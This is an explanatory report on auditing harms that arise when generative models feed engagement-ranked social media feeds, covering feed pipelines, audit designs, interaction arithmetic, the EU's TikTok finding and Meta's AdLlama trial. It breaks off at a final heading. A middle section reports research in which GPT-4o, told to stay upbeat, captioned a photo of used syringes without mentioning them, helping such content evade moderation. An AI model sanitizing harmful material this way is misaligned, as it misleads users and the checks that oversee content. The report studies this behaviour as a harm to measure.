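# Auditing the harms of generative AI combined with engagement-ranked feeds

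## How generators, engagement-ranked feeds and audits work

Social media feeds now carry large amounts of text, images and video that people made with generative AI. Generators and rankers both shape what users see in these feeds. A generator is a generative model, with the product around it, that produces text, images, audio or video. A ranker is the part of a recommender system that orders candidate items for a given user, usually by predicting engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, sharing or replying. Companies mostly test generators and rankers separately. An audit of the two together looks for harms that the separate tests miss, such as a feed filling up with generated videos that are each acceptable alone but distressing in bulk. Few studies have measured these harms on a live platform, so most of what researchers know about the combination comes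 from simulations or from work on one component.

### How a platform builds a feed

A large platform hosts far more items than it could score each time someone opens the app, so it first makes a rough selection, called the candidate pool, and the ranker chooses from that. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared Facebook, Reddit, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that all five select an inventory, rank it and then assemble the feed. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), also published by the institute, Arvind Narayanan puts the typical pool at a few hundred items.

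X has published an unusually detailed account of its pipeline. It released the code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the May version of the documentation, X (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search across everyone else's posts. A model converts the user's engagement history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose lists most closely match the user's. A post that this stage misses never reaches the ranker, however engaging it might have been. Platforms sometimes widen the pool for that reason. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes a retrieval step for Facebook Reels that explicitly looks for videos a user's close friends have interacted with.

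X's ranker then estimates fifteen probabilities for each candidate post, including the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author or report it. The ranker borrows its architecture from Grok-1, a language model, but outputs probabilities instead of text. Rankers of this type estimate how similar users responded to similar posts. A new post, including any newly generated by AI, has no record of responses, so the ranker relies more on its content at first and more on user behaviour as responses accumulate, as Narayanan explains.

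The platform then combines the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

On X, likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher, as an example with invented figures shows. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a quarrelsome post has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the quarrelsome post 0.09. If a reply has a weight of 5 instead, the photo scores 0.15 and the quarrelsome post 0.29. If the quarrelsome post also has a 0.4% chance of a report, with a weight of −50, its score drops to 0.09 and the photo leads again. Platforms adjust these weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed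 Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, so an audit describes a feed as it was at the time.

The platform sorts posts by score and then adjusts the order. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and removes spam, violence and gore. Other platforms make similar changes and also insert advertisements at this stage. X describes its rule against repetition as applying to authors, so fifty near-identical clips from fifty accounts would not trigger it.

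An exposure is the display of an item to an account, whether or not the item affects anyone. Platforms record each exposure, engineers retrain the ranker on these records, and the cycle repeats. According to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), every post that LinkedIn displays becomes a training example, labelled with what the member did next, such as dwelling past a time threshold, liking, commenting or sharing. Posts that nobody was shown contribute no training examples. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

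Predictions of engagement are poor for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in aggregate, which is one reason an auditor can conclude little from a single account.

Some companies also use signals other than engagement to rank feeds. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that is trained on survey answers about users' interests and feeds into the final scoring formula. Meta cited improved user retention as evidence that the change had worked.

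### What the separate tests measure

To test a generator for safety, a developer typically puts together a large set of prompts, including attempts to extract forbidden material, and has people or a classifier judge each response against a policy. The result is a rate, such as the share of responses that break the policy. Developers also test long conversations and agents that carry out tasks, but these tests also measure only what the generator produces, not how many people later see it or what other content they see with it.

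Tests of a ranker start from items that already exist. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) follows a common procedure. It sets aside the last days of a video platform's logs, counts a video as watched if the viewer played more than half of it, and checks whether the model placed watched videos above unwatched ones. One of its metrics, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit for correct choices near the top of the feed. Another, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen watched video outscores a randomly chosen unwatched one. The paper also tracks whether the model favours short or popular videos. A model could do well on all of these measures while recommending harmful videos, if people watched them.

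The two kinds of test leave a gap. Suppose one in every thousand of a generator's outputs is harmful, and its developer considers this rate tolerable. Suppose too that people upload all the outputs, and the harmful ones hold attention so well that the ranker shows each of them fifty times as often as an ordinary one. Harmful items then make up nearly 5% of exposures to the generator's outputs. The safety test accurately measured the share of outputs that are harmful, but it didn't account for how often people are shown each one.

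The ranker's test fails because the standard metrics assume a fixed catalogue and stable patterns of use, as Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models*. A generator can add thousands of items that resemble nothing in the held-out logs. The paper also notes that accuracy metrics do not measure content safety.

Live trials come closer to testing the generator and the feed together. When a company gives a new ranker to some of its users and compares them with the rest, the candidate pool includes whatever generated items people have uploaded by then. But the results depend on what the company chooses to measure. LinkedIn's key online metrics, for example, are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. Both groups of users also draw on much the same supply of items, so the comparison isolates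 the effect of the new ranker and provides little evidence of what the generated items contributed.

A generator built into a recommender can also weaken the recommender's safeguards. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest asked GPT-4o to caption a photograph of rubbish and used syringes, keeping the tone positive and uplifting where possible. The caption invited readers to join a movement for a cleaner planet and left out the syringes. Without the tone instruction, the model described them accurately. Herlihy and colleagues warn that such positive captions make harmful content less likely to be flagged, especially where an automated check reads the caption without the image. They used selected examples, which show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

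A harm that appears, or passes a stated threshold, only when generator and ranker operate together is a combination harm.

### Three ways of joining a generator to a ranker

In the simplest arrangement, outside creators make items with a generator and upload them to a platform, without any cooperation between the companies. A student in the Philippines used ChatGPT and the video generator KlingAI to make short cartoons about a kitten, and the channel had nearly 500 million views by August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. The student's best month brought in $9,000 in advertising revenue. In this arrangement, the generator's developer has records of the prompts and the platform has records of who was shown the items, but neither routinely has the other's records.

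A platform can instead offer its own generator alongside its feed. For example, YouTube's app includes AI features that create video backgrounds, and X offers the chatbot Grok. One company then holds the records of both the generator and the feed, which makes them easier to test together, at least for that company.

Generators and rankers are most closely connected when a developer trains the generator on engagement data, so that the user responses that guide the ranker also shape what the generator makes. Meta, for example, trained AdLlama, a language model that writes advertising text, to favour wording with higher click-through rates. The two components may eventually become harder to distinguish. In *Recommendation with Generative Models*, Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024) describe recommenders that could either pick an existing video for a user or make a personalised one on the spot.

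### What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit is a systematic investigation of how an algorithm behaves, usually through its outputs across many cases, to judge it against some standard. The method descends from field experiments on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audits to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compared the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way.

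One of their examples anticipates the problem of generated content. In 2012 a group of YouTube uploaders put their own cleavage in their video thumbnails and marked the videos as "responses" to popular clips, often about news and politics. This presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend them to the same viewers. The uploaders broke no law and YouTube's engineers had not intended the result. A single recommendation of this sort would prove very little, Sandvig and colleagues argue, and only a systematic study could establish whether there was a pattern. (They add that nobody had done one.)

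Most outside auditors have only black-box access, which means they can choose inputs and record outputs but cannot inspect the code, the model's parameters, the training data or the internal logs. For a generator, the input is a prompt and the output is the response, so an auditor controls the input almost completely. A feed is harder to probe because its inputs include an account's stated age, its location, whom it follows and all its past activity, and its output is a sequence of items that changes constantly. Auditors also cannot see the candidate pool, the set of items the ranker chooses from. If 30% of the items in an account's feed are generated, an auditor cannot tell from the feed alone whether the pool has the same share or whether generated items are rare in the pool and the ranker strongly favours them.

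Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs.

| Design | What the auditor does | What the auditor can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the algorithm and reads it | The stages, the objective and the rules, but not what any user received |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users, or collects data they agree to share | Users' recollections, or the items their real accounts displayed |
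| Scraping audit | Sends a platform repeated automated requests | Public pages, search results and counts, but rarely a personal feed |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs accounts by computer program | What the platform displays to a specified profile with specified behaviour |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pays people, or recruits volunteers, to carry out set tasks | What the platform returns to human testers doing those tasks |

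Code audits have a precedent in airline reservation systems. American Airlines biased its SABRE system towards its own flights, and in 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their sorting criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would achieve as much today. Expert programmers disagreed publicly about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code did, and investigators had to run it on data to find out. Sandvig and colleagues conclude that an algorithm may cause harm only in combination with particular data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly questions whether X's publication of part of its code brings clarity. Since May, X has also supplied a small trained model on which outsiders can run retrieval and ranking themselves, so they can experiment, though only on a smaller version of the system that serves users.

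A user audit has the advantage of studying real people in ordinary use. In the data-sharing version, which researchers now often call "data donation", participants install a browser extension or hand over screenshots and saved pages. Surveys rely instead on people's accounts of their own behaviour, which can be badly wrong. Donated data still does not establish why users were shown particular content. If teenagers who donate data received more generated dieting videos than adults, the ranker may have responded to their age, their past viewing or the accounts they follow. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and people are reluctant to share data on sensitive subjects.

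Scraping is useful for finding out what content a platform offers. A journalist at The Atlantic queried Netflix's web addresses in sequence and found 76,897 micro-genres of film. An auditor could similarly count the public videos on a topic that carry an AI label, but would not learn who was shown them.

Only sock puppet and crowdsourced audits let the auditor assign conditions at random. If two sets of accounts are identical except for their stated age, a consistent difference between their feeds points to age as the cause. Auditors can also give sock puppets characteristics that real users might not want to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. Sandvig and colleagues still preferred crowdsourcing, largely because they expected automated accounts to violate platforms' terms of service and possibly the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They also did not settle how many false accounts an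 auditor could add before the accounts disturbed the algorithm. A sock puppet audit measures exposure, but finding out whether the items affected anyone requires human participants.

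## What it means for a harm to come from the combination

To show that a generator and a ranker cause a harm together, an auditor has to know what would have happened without one or both of them. This requires measuring the same outcome under four conditions: with both, with only the generator, with only the ranker, and with neither.

| | Ranker off | Ranker on |
|---|---|---|
| Generator off | Y00 | Y01 |
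| Generator on | Y10 | Y11 |

Y stands for whatever the auditor measures, such as the share of exposures that go to dieting videos, or the number of users per thousand who report distress. The first digit records whether the generator is on, and the second whether the ranker is. The interaction contrast is:

Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

The generator alone changes the outcome by Y10 − Y00, and the ranker alone changes it by Y01 − Y00. If the two effects simply added up, the outcome with both components would be the starting point, Y00, plus both changes, which equals Y10 + Y01 − Y00. The contrast is the real outcome, Y11, minus that sum. A positive contrast means that the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects. A negative contrast means that the effects overlap, or that one component partly cancels the other.

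An audit's result depends heavily on how the auditor switches off the ranker and the generator. The auditor could switch the ranker off by showing posts in order of arrival or by drawing them at random. These baselines differ because a chronological feed shows more from accounts that post often, and generators make frequent posting easy. To switch the generator off, the auditor could remove the generated items and leave a smaller pool, or replace them with an equal number of human-made ones. Both methods capture anything distinctive about generated items, but removal also captures the effect of their extra volume.

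The companies' usual tests cannot fill in the four cells because they measure different things, and subtracting an accuracy score from a rate of rule-breaking outputs would be meaningless. The contrast also includes the sampling error of all four measurements, so estimating it takes many more accounts than comparing two feeds.

### More items, same ranker

A generator can make a feed worse without making any single item worse. Suppose a platform holds 10,000 items, and 1% of them are borderline, meaning they come close to breaking the rules without doing so. The ranker gives every item an engagement score. The scores of ordinary items follow a bell curve, and the scores of borderline items follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. Borderline items are therefore more engaging on average, though many ordinary items outscore many borderline ones.

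The feed shows the 100 highest-scoring items. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "top-k" rule and describes it as the classic choice for recommenders in production. A generator then expands the pool to 100,000 items. The new items have the same 1% borderline share and spread of scores as the old ones.

| Items in the pool | Borderline share, unranked feed | Borderline share, top 100 by score |
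|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 8.7% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 16.2% |

With 10,000 items, an item needs a score about 2.36 standard deviations above the ordinary average to reach the top 100. About 91 of the 9,900 ordinary items (0.92%) score that high, as do about 9 of the 100 borderline items (8.7%). With 100,000 items, the threshold for the same 100 places rises to about 3.14 standard deviations, and 84 of the 99,000 ordinary items and 16 of the 1,000 borderline items reach it.

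The higher bar causes the difference. A borderline item is about 9.5 times as likely as an ordinary one to clear the lower bar and about 19 times as likely to clear the higher one, because the ratio between the upper tails of two shifted bell curves grows as the bar rises. The extra supply adds 7.5 percentage points in a ranked feed and nothing in an unranked one, so the interaction contrast is 16.2 − 1 − 8.7 + 1, or 7.5 points.

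The result depends on the shape of the curves. If scores fell off exponentially instead, still with a standard deviation of one, borderline items would be 2.7 times as likely as ordinary ones to score above any high cutoff. The ranked feed would then be about 2.7% borderline whether the pool held 10,000 items or 100,000, and the contrast would be zero. With even heavier tails, extra supply would reduce the borderline share. An auditor would need a platform's real scores to know which case applies.

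Real platforms score only the few hundred items that survive a rough first selection. They make that selection partly by predicted interest, so a larger stock of items makes competition tougher at that stage too. If they selected at random, a tenfold larger stock would leave the feed unchanged. Adding 90,000 human-made videos would have the same effect as adding 90,000 generated ones. The generator is a cause only to the extent that people would not have made those items without it, which is a factual question about creators.

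### Thresholds and scales

A harm can count as a combination harm even when the interaction contrast is zero. For example, a feed might deliver 2 distressing videos an hour with neither component, 6 with only the generator, 6 with only the ranker and 10 with both. The contrast is 10 − 6 − 6 + 2 = 0, so each component adds 4 videos an hour regardless of the other. If the limit is 8 an hour, only the full system exceeds it, which is enough to make this a combination harm.

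A threshold is weak because someone has to choose it. Each component alone would break a limit of 5, and nothing would break a limit of 11. An auditor who picked the limit after seeing the results could make a combination harm appear or vanish, so the auditor has to set and justify the limit beforehand. A positive contrast can also be trivial. For example, outcomes of 1, 1, 1 and 3 give a contrast of 2 but stay far below a limit of 8.

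The contrast is more useful for choosing a remedy. In the feed with the distressing videos, withdrawing the generator removes four videos an hour with or without the ranker. In the supply example, shrinking the pool back to 10,000 items would not help in an unranked feed but would nearly halve the borderline share of a ranked one.

An interaction can also exist on one scale but not on another. Suppose the number of people harmed per thousand users is 1 with neither component, 2 with only the generator, 3 with only the ranker and 6 with both. The generator doubles the harm, the ranker triples it, and together they multiply it by six. There is no interaction on a ratio scale, where (Y11 × Y00) ÷ (Y10 × Y01) would have to differ from 1 and here equals 1. On the additive scale, the contrast is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, and any value other than 0 is an interaction.

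| Case | Y00, Y10, Y01, Y11 | Additive contrast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply example, % of feed | 1, 1, 8.7, 16.2 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Distressing videos per hour | 2, 6, 6, 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| People harmed per thousand | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 2 | 1 |

The additive scale is the right one for counting people harmed. On a platform with 10 million users, a contrast of 2 per thousand means 20,000 more people harmed than the separate effects would predict, even though the ratio is 1. A regulator can also use the additive scale to see what a remedy would achieve. Withdrawing the generator prevents harm to three people per thousand if the ranker is running and one per thousand if it is not. This difference does not show up in the ratio, because withdrawing the generator halves the harm in both cases.

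If neither component protects anyone from harm, the additive contrast is the number of users who come to harm only when both components are running, minus the number for whom either one alone is enough. Other users don't affect the contrast, whether they would come to harm anyway, would never come to harm, or are vulnerable to one particular component. A contrast of 2 per thousand therefore means that at least two users in every thousand come to harm only because of the combination.

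A contrast of zero does not rule such people out, because the effects in the two groups may cancel out. Epidemiologists also choose between additive and ratio scales when two exposures act together, and they generally prefer the additive scale for public health decisions. Ratios are still useful for describing how strongly a ranker favours a type of content, especially when comparing platforms that start from different levels.

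### Why passing component tests does not certify the whole

The case against relying on component tests can be put in one equation. Let h be the share of items that are harmful, and let exposure be the number of times the platform displays an item. Then:

harmful share of exposures = h + (covariance of exposure and harmfulness ÷ average exposure)

The covariance is positive if the platform displays harmful items more often than others and negative if it displays them less often. A generator's safety test estimates h, but neither component's test estimates the covariance, which can be much larger than h. In the supply example with 100,000 items, h is 1% and the covariance term adds another 15.2 percentage points. A feed could therefore have almost no borderline items or be full of them, and the two test results could be the same.

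Stricter tests of each component would be enough to prevent some harms. If a generator never produced a harmful item, no ranker could display one. Weaker conditions would also be enough. If one output in a thousand is harmful, and the platform guarantees that it never displays any item more than five times as often as any other, then harmful items can make up at most 0.5% of exposures to the generator's outputs. But that guarantee depends on how the generator and ranker are connected, so testing either one alone cannot verify it. This case for component testing also assumes that harm comes from single items, so it doesn't cover a feed that hurts people through repetition.

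In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT safety engineering researcher Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, unlike reliability, which a part can have on its own. One of the book's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Its landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them. The software was designed to treat a signal from the legs as touchdown, so it most probably shut down the engines while the craft was still descending, although no component had failed. Leveson starts from the losses a system must avoid and works back to the limits each component has to respect. For a feed, that might mean first deciding how much dieting content a teenager may see in a day, and then what the ranker must cap and what the generator must label.

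The argument also has a mathematical version. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied whether decision rules that are fair on their own remain fair when a system combines them. They mostly used individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of each outcome. In their running example, two advertisers compete for an advertising slot, one offering jobs and the other household goods.

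Advertisers that each bid fairly can still produce an unfair outcome when they compete. In a hypothetical example, two people are equally qualified for a job, and a jobs advertiser bids for each of them half the time, which is fair. A household goods advertiser bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, which is also fair because their interest in household goods differs. If the household goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement 10% of the time (20% × 50%) and the second sees it 40% of the time (80% × 50%).

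Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, no matter how the platform settles ties. The theorem shows only that some fair rules combine badly, but Dwork and Ilvento believe the problem is common in practice. They cite research in which advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing harder for some people's attention.

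Their remedy changes how the system combines the two advertisers, without changing the advertisers themselves. The platform first picks an advertiser at random, and only that advertiser decides whether to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each person in the example sees the job advertisement 25% of the time. Their paper also shows that components that look unfair can combine into a fair system. Testing the components separately is therefore not enough to conclude that the whole system is fair or unfair. By the same reasoning, a generator with a poor safety score might do little damage if the ranker seldom displays its worst outputs.

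They also discuss what to measure. A student applying to college cares about getting into at least one, with enough financial aid to attend, so checking each college's decisions separately can miss what matters. The equivalent for a feed might be everything a user sees in a week. The theorem is about advertisers and fairness, so applying it to generators and harm is an analogy, but a fairly close one. In a feed, too, many suppliers compete for a few places, and what one supplies changes how many people the others reach.

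### Generators inside the recommender

In these examples the generator supplies items and the ranker chooses among them. A generator can also work inside the recommender, writing captions or rephrasing searches. Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest sorted the harms that can result into three groups. Representational harms demean people or misstate who they are, as when a search for "bi pride outfit ideas" returns gay pride shirts. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system ignores something the user specified, such as skin tone in a search for make-up. These two kinds of harm existed before generative models, which add new causes.

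One new cause of harm is a safety instruction that makes the model leave out part of what the user asked for. Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to expand on the search "outfits for women 50+" and told it not to mention the user's sensitive attributes. It suggested searches such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style". A test of whether the model followed the instruction would count this as a success, and a ranker could then find excellent matches for the suggested search, but the user still wouldn't get the results for women 50+ that she had asked for.

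Herlihy and colleagues' third group, semantic misalignment, covers outputs whose meaning departs from the input. A model may invent claims, or draw attention to someone's ethnicity or disability when it is irrelevant to the task. It may also describe harmful material in cheerful terms, which they call "sanitization", as in an upbeat caption for a photograph of used syringes. Instructions in a prompt or training that rewards agreeable answers can cause sanitization, even when they are meant to prevent harm.

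This counts as a combination harm because it needs both the generator and the recommender. Without the generator, the platform's checks would have had to use the photograph or an accurate description of it. The caption would mislead hardly anyone if the recommender were absent. However, the claim that the photograph reaches users is an inference, not a measurement.

The four conditions fit this arrangement less neatly because a model that exists only to write captions for a recommender has no natural "generator only" condition. An auditor could still compare the recommender with and without the model, or with and without the instruction to be positive, but would learn only the effect of that one change, not the full contrast among the four conditions.

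### A recommender that displays nothing harmful

Chee and colleagues go further and model a recommender that never displays a harmful item, though harmful items exist elsewhere on the internet. At each step the user either picks one of the recommendations or ignores them and chooses from everything available, including harmful items. The user looks elsewhere less often when the recommendations are more appealing.

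If the user's tastes never change, this arrangement is benign. Each click on a safe recommendation takes up time the user could have spent on something harmful, so the top-k rule minimises harm by maximising clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that adding a penalty for harm to the recommender's objective then changes nothing, however large the penalty. Because the recommender reduces harm in this case, the interaction contrast between harmful supply and the recommender is negative.

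The second version of the model assumes that people come to like what they consume. The user's tastes drift a little towards each item chosen, while an inherent preference pulls them back. A permitted item that resembles harmful content can therefore move the user's tastes towards that content, which makes a harmful choice more likely the next time the user ignores the recommendations. A recommender that treats tastes as fixed does not account for this effect. Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious fix, alternating between finding the best recommendations for the user's current tastes and updating the tastes to match, can fall short of the best policy by any amount.

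They tested the idea on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, counting a film as harmful if IMDb gave it a "severe" parental warning in any category. For each of five genres, they took 100 films and 100 users and computed where the users' tastes would settle. Among science fiction films, the policy that treated tastes as fixed led to a harmful choice 5.4% of the time. A policy that anticipated the drift in tastes reduced this to 3.7% and raised the click rate from 75% to 81%. The ratings were real, but the users' reactions came from the model, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence of how large its effect is on any platform.

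The model contains no generator, but a generator could serve as the outside supply, for example as a website or chatbot that produces extreme dieting advice on request. An auditor who recorded every item in the feed would find no harmful exposures. To detect the harm, the auditor would have to track what people looked for afterwards.

### TikTok and the premise that neither part is harmful alone

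The idea of a combination harm is most useful when each component looks acceptable by itself. The European Commission disputes that this is true of TikTok's feed, a very large ranker. On November 6, 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and this can harm people when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole". Its spokesperson listed stress, anxiety, low self-esteem and worsening eating disorders among the possible effects (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

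*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Their examples included "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend, which officials said could look harmless in isolation but did damage through repetition, particularly to young and vulnerable people. The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They concluded that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

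In *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, Chan (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The company said the findings misrepresented how its platform works, and that it had a strong record of protecting users and gave them direct control over what they see. TikTok can examine and contest the evidence before the Commission decides. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly ask for.

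The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests on whether repetition can do harm even when every video is acceptable. In its risk assessment for 2025, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may affect well-being even when the videos follow its rules, as Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on such themes. The two sides dispute how well this works, and the assessment offers little evidence. TikTok does not state there how much repetition it tolerates, and it supports its rating of the remaining risk by citing removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola notes, dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so a count of removals cannot show whether users are still being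 recommended repeated videos on the same theme.

TikTok may have better evidence than it has published. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which described a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users would directly estimate the effect of the changes.

If the finding stands, a ranker can cross a reasonable threshold of harm without a generator. In the notation of the four conditions, Y01 is already too high. The rabbit hole would then come from the ranker combined with ordinary videos, and calling it a combination harm of ranker and generator would understate the ranker's role. In the supply example, too, the ranker alone raises the borderline share from 1% to 8.7%. If the limit is 10%, the rise to 16.2% with the generator added is a combination harm, but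 if the limit is 5%, the ranker already exceeds it alone.

The finding is an imperfect measurement of Y01, though. The Commission's notice does not mention generated content, and TikTok's feed already contains some, so the investigators presumably studied a mixture of generated and other content. Officials have also kept their specific testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so outsiders cannot check what baseline they used or repeat the work without generated videos.

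A generator could still make an existing rabbit hole deeper, depending on how many videos people already make about its theme. One Commission official spoke of chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos. For popular themes such as dieting, human creators evidently supply enough to fill such a chain, so generated videos might add little. But if people post only ten new videos a day about an obscure fasting regime, a ranker runs out of new ones after showing a user ten. If a generator adds ninety more, the ranker can show a hundred. An auditor looking for a positive interaction contrast would therefore do better to start with themes on which human-made videos are scarce.

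## How a generator and a ranker shape each other

In the fasting example, a generator adds ninety videos and then stops. Real creators keep making videos, and they can see which of their earlier ones did well. What the ranker promotes today can therefore affect what people generate tomorrow, and the new items then become candidates and training data for the ranker. This feedback loop has four steps:

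1. A generator produces variants of an item, such as ten openings for the same video.
2. The ranker allocates exposure among them.
3. The platform logs how people respond.
4. The developer retrains the generator on the variants that won, or the person using it changes the prompts, and the cycle starts again.

Even without a generator, a ranker is part of a feedback loop, because engineers retrain it on users' responses to the items it selected. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) examined how this loop strengthens a recommender's bias towards popular items. Recommendations became less diverse over time and users became more alike, and the effect was generally stronger for users in the minority group. With a fixed catalogue, the loop can only redistribute exposure among existing items, but a generator can add new items similar to those that did best.

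An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can compound. Creators use a generator to make health videos in two styles, accurate and exaggerated. At the start, 1% of the videos are exaggerated. Viewers click on 4% of the accurate videos they see and 5% of the exaggerated ones. In each round, the creators replace all their videos and divide the new ones between the two styles in proportion to the clicks each style received.

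ratio after n rounds = starting ratio × (relative exposure × relative click rate)ⁿ

The ratio of exaggerated videos to accurate ones starts at 1 to 99. The relative click rate is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25. If the platform displays videos at random, the relative exposure is 1 and the ratio grows by 25% a round. If a ranker displays each exaggerated video 1.25 times as often as each accurate one, the ratio grows by about 56% a round (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56).

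| Exaggerated share of exposures | Random display | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any copying | 1% | 1.2% |
| After 10 rounds of copying | 8.6% | 52.3% |

The interaction contrast here measures how much the effect of copying, compared with no copying, differs between ranked and random display. It is zero on the first day and just over 43 percentage points after ten rounds.

The size of the contrast depends on what creators respond to. If they corrected for exposure and responded only to the click rate, the contrast after ten rounds would be under 2 points. Creators can see their view counts and often earn money from views, so they probably respond more to totals than to rates. The example also assumes that click rates stay constant. If viewers grew tired of exaggeration, the loop would slow or reverse.

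### Retrained models and copied prompts

A developer can create a feedback loop between the generator and the ranker by retraining the generator on engagement data. Creators can also create one without any change to the model, by reusing the prompts whose outputs got views and dropping the rest.

If the developer retrains the model, rerunning the safety test may reveal that its outputs have become worse. But the test can't detect a change in uploads that comes from creators changing their prompts, because the test's own prompts have stayed the same.

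The remedies also differ, because a developer can change what it trains the model to do but has little control over creators, who respond to what platforms pay. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) simulates creators who choose between making content by hand and generating it more cheaply. When the platform offered no compensation, they generated everything. In a version that ran for ten periods, small distortions in the first model's output grew until a later model's output clustered around a single point. This loop makes content more alike, which is not necessarily harmful. The simulated creators weigh revenue against cost by a fixed rule, so the result is weak evidence of how fast real creators would switch to AI.

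### Meta's experiment with advertising text

Meta has trained a generator on clicks and tested it live. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which powers a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use up to five versions of an ad, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best.

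Advertisers were already testing several human-written wordings of the same ad, with the same image, title and targeting. Jiang and colleagues, who all work or worked at Meta, paired these wordings and marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which scores text by how well it is likely to perform. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write higher-scoring text, with penalties for length and for differing too much from the model they started with.

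The ranker may have influenced AdLlama's training data. Two wordings of an ad can have the same target audience but reach different people within it if the delivery system predicts that different people will click on them. A higher click-through rate could then partly reflect better delivery, and AdLlama would have learned from how the system delivered the ads as well as from readers' tastes.

The test ran for ten weeks from February 16, 2024, and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate a curated set of ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, although they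 did not create more ads.

The experiment covers only part of the loop. Meta trained AdLlama once, on past data, and did not retrain it on the results of the ads it helped write. Advertisers with AdLlama received more clicks but no detectable increase in impressions, so at the advertiser level, success did not lead to more exposure. Advertisers could also edit or reject every suggestion before it reached the feed.

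Both groups of advertisers had a generator and used the same delivery system, so the experiment compares two versions of Y11 and does not estimate the other three conditions. It also measured clicks rather than harm. Text may attract more clicks because it is clearer or because it is more misleading, and the results are consistent with either.

### Simulated audiences and truthfulness

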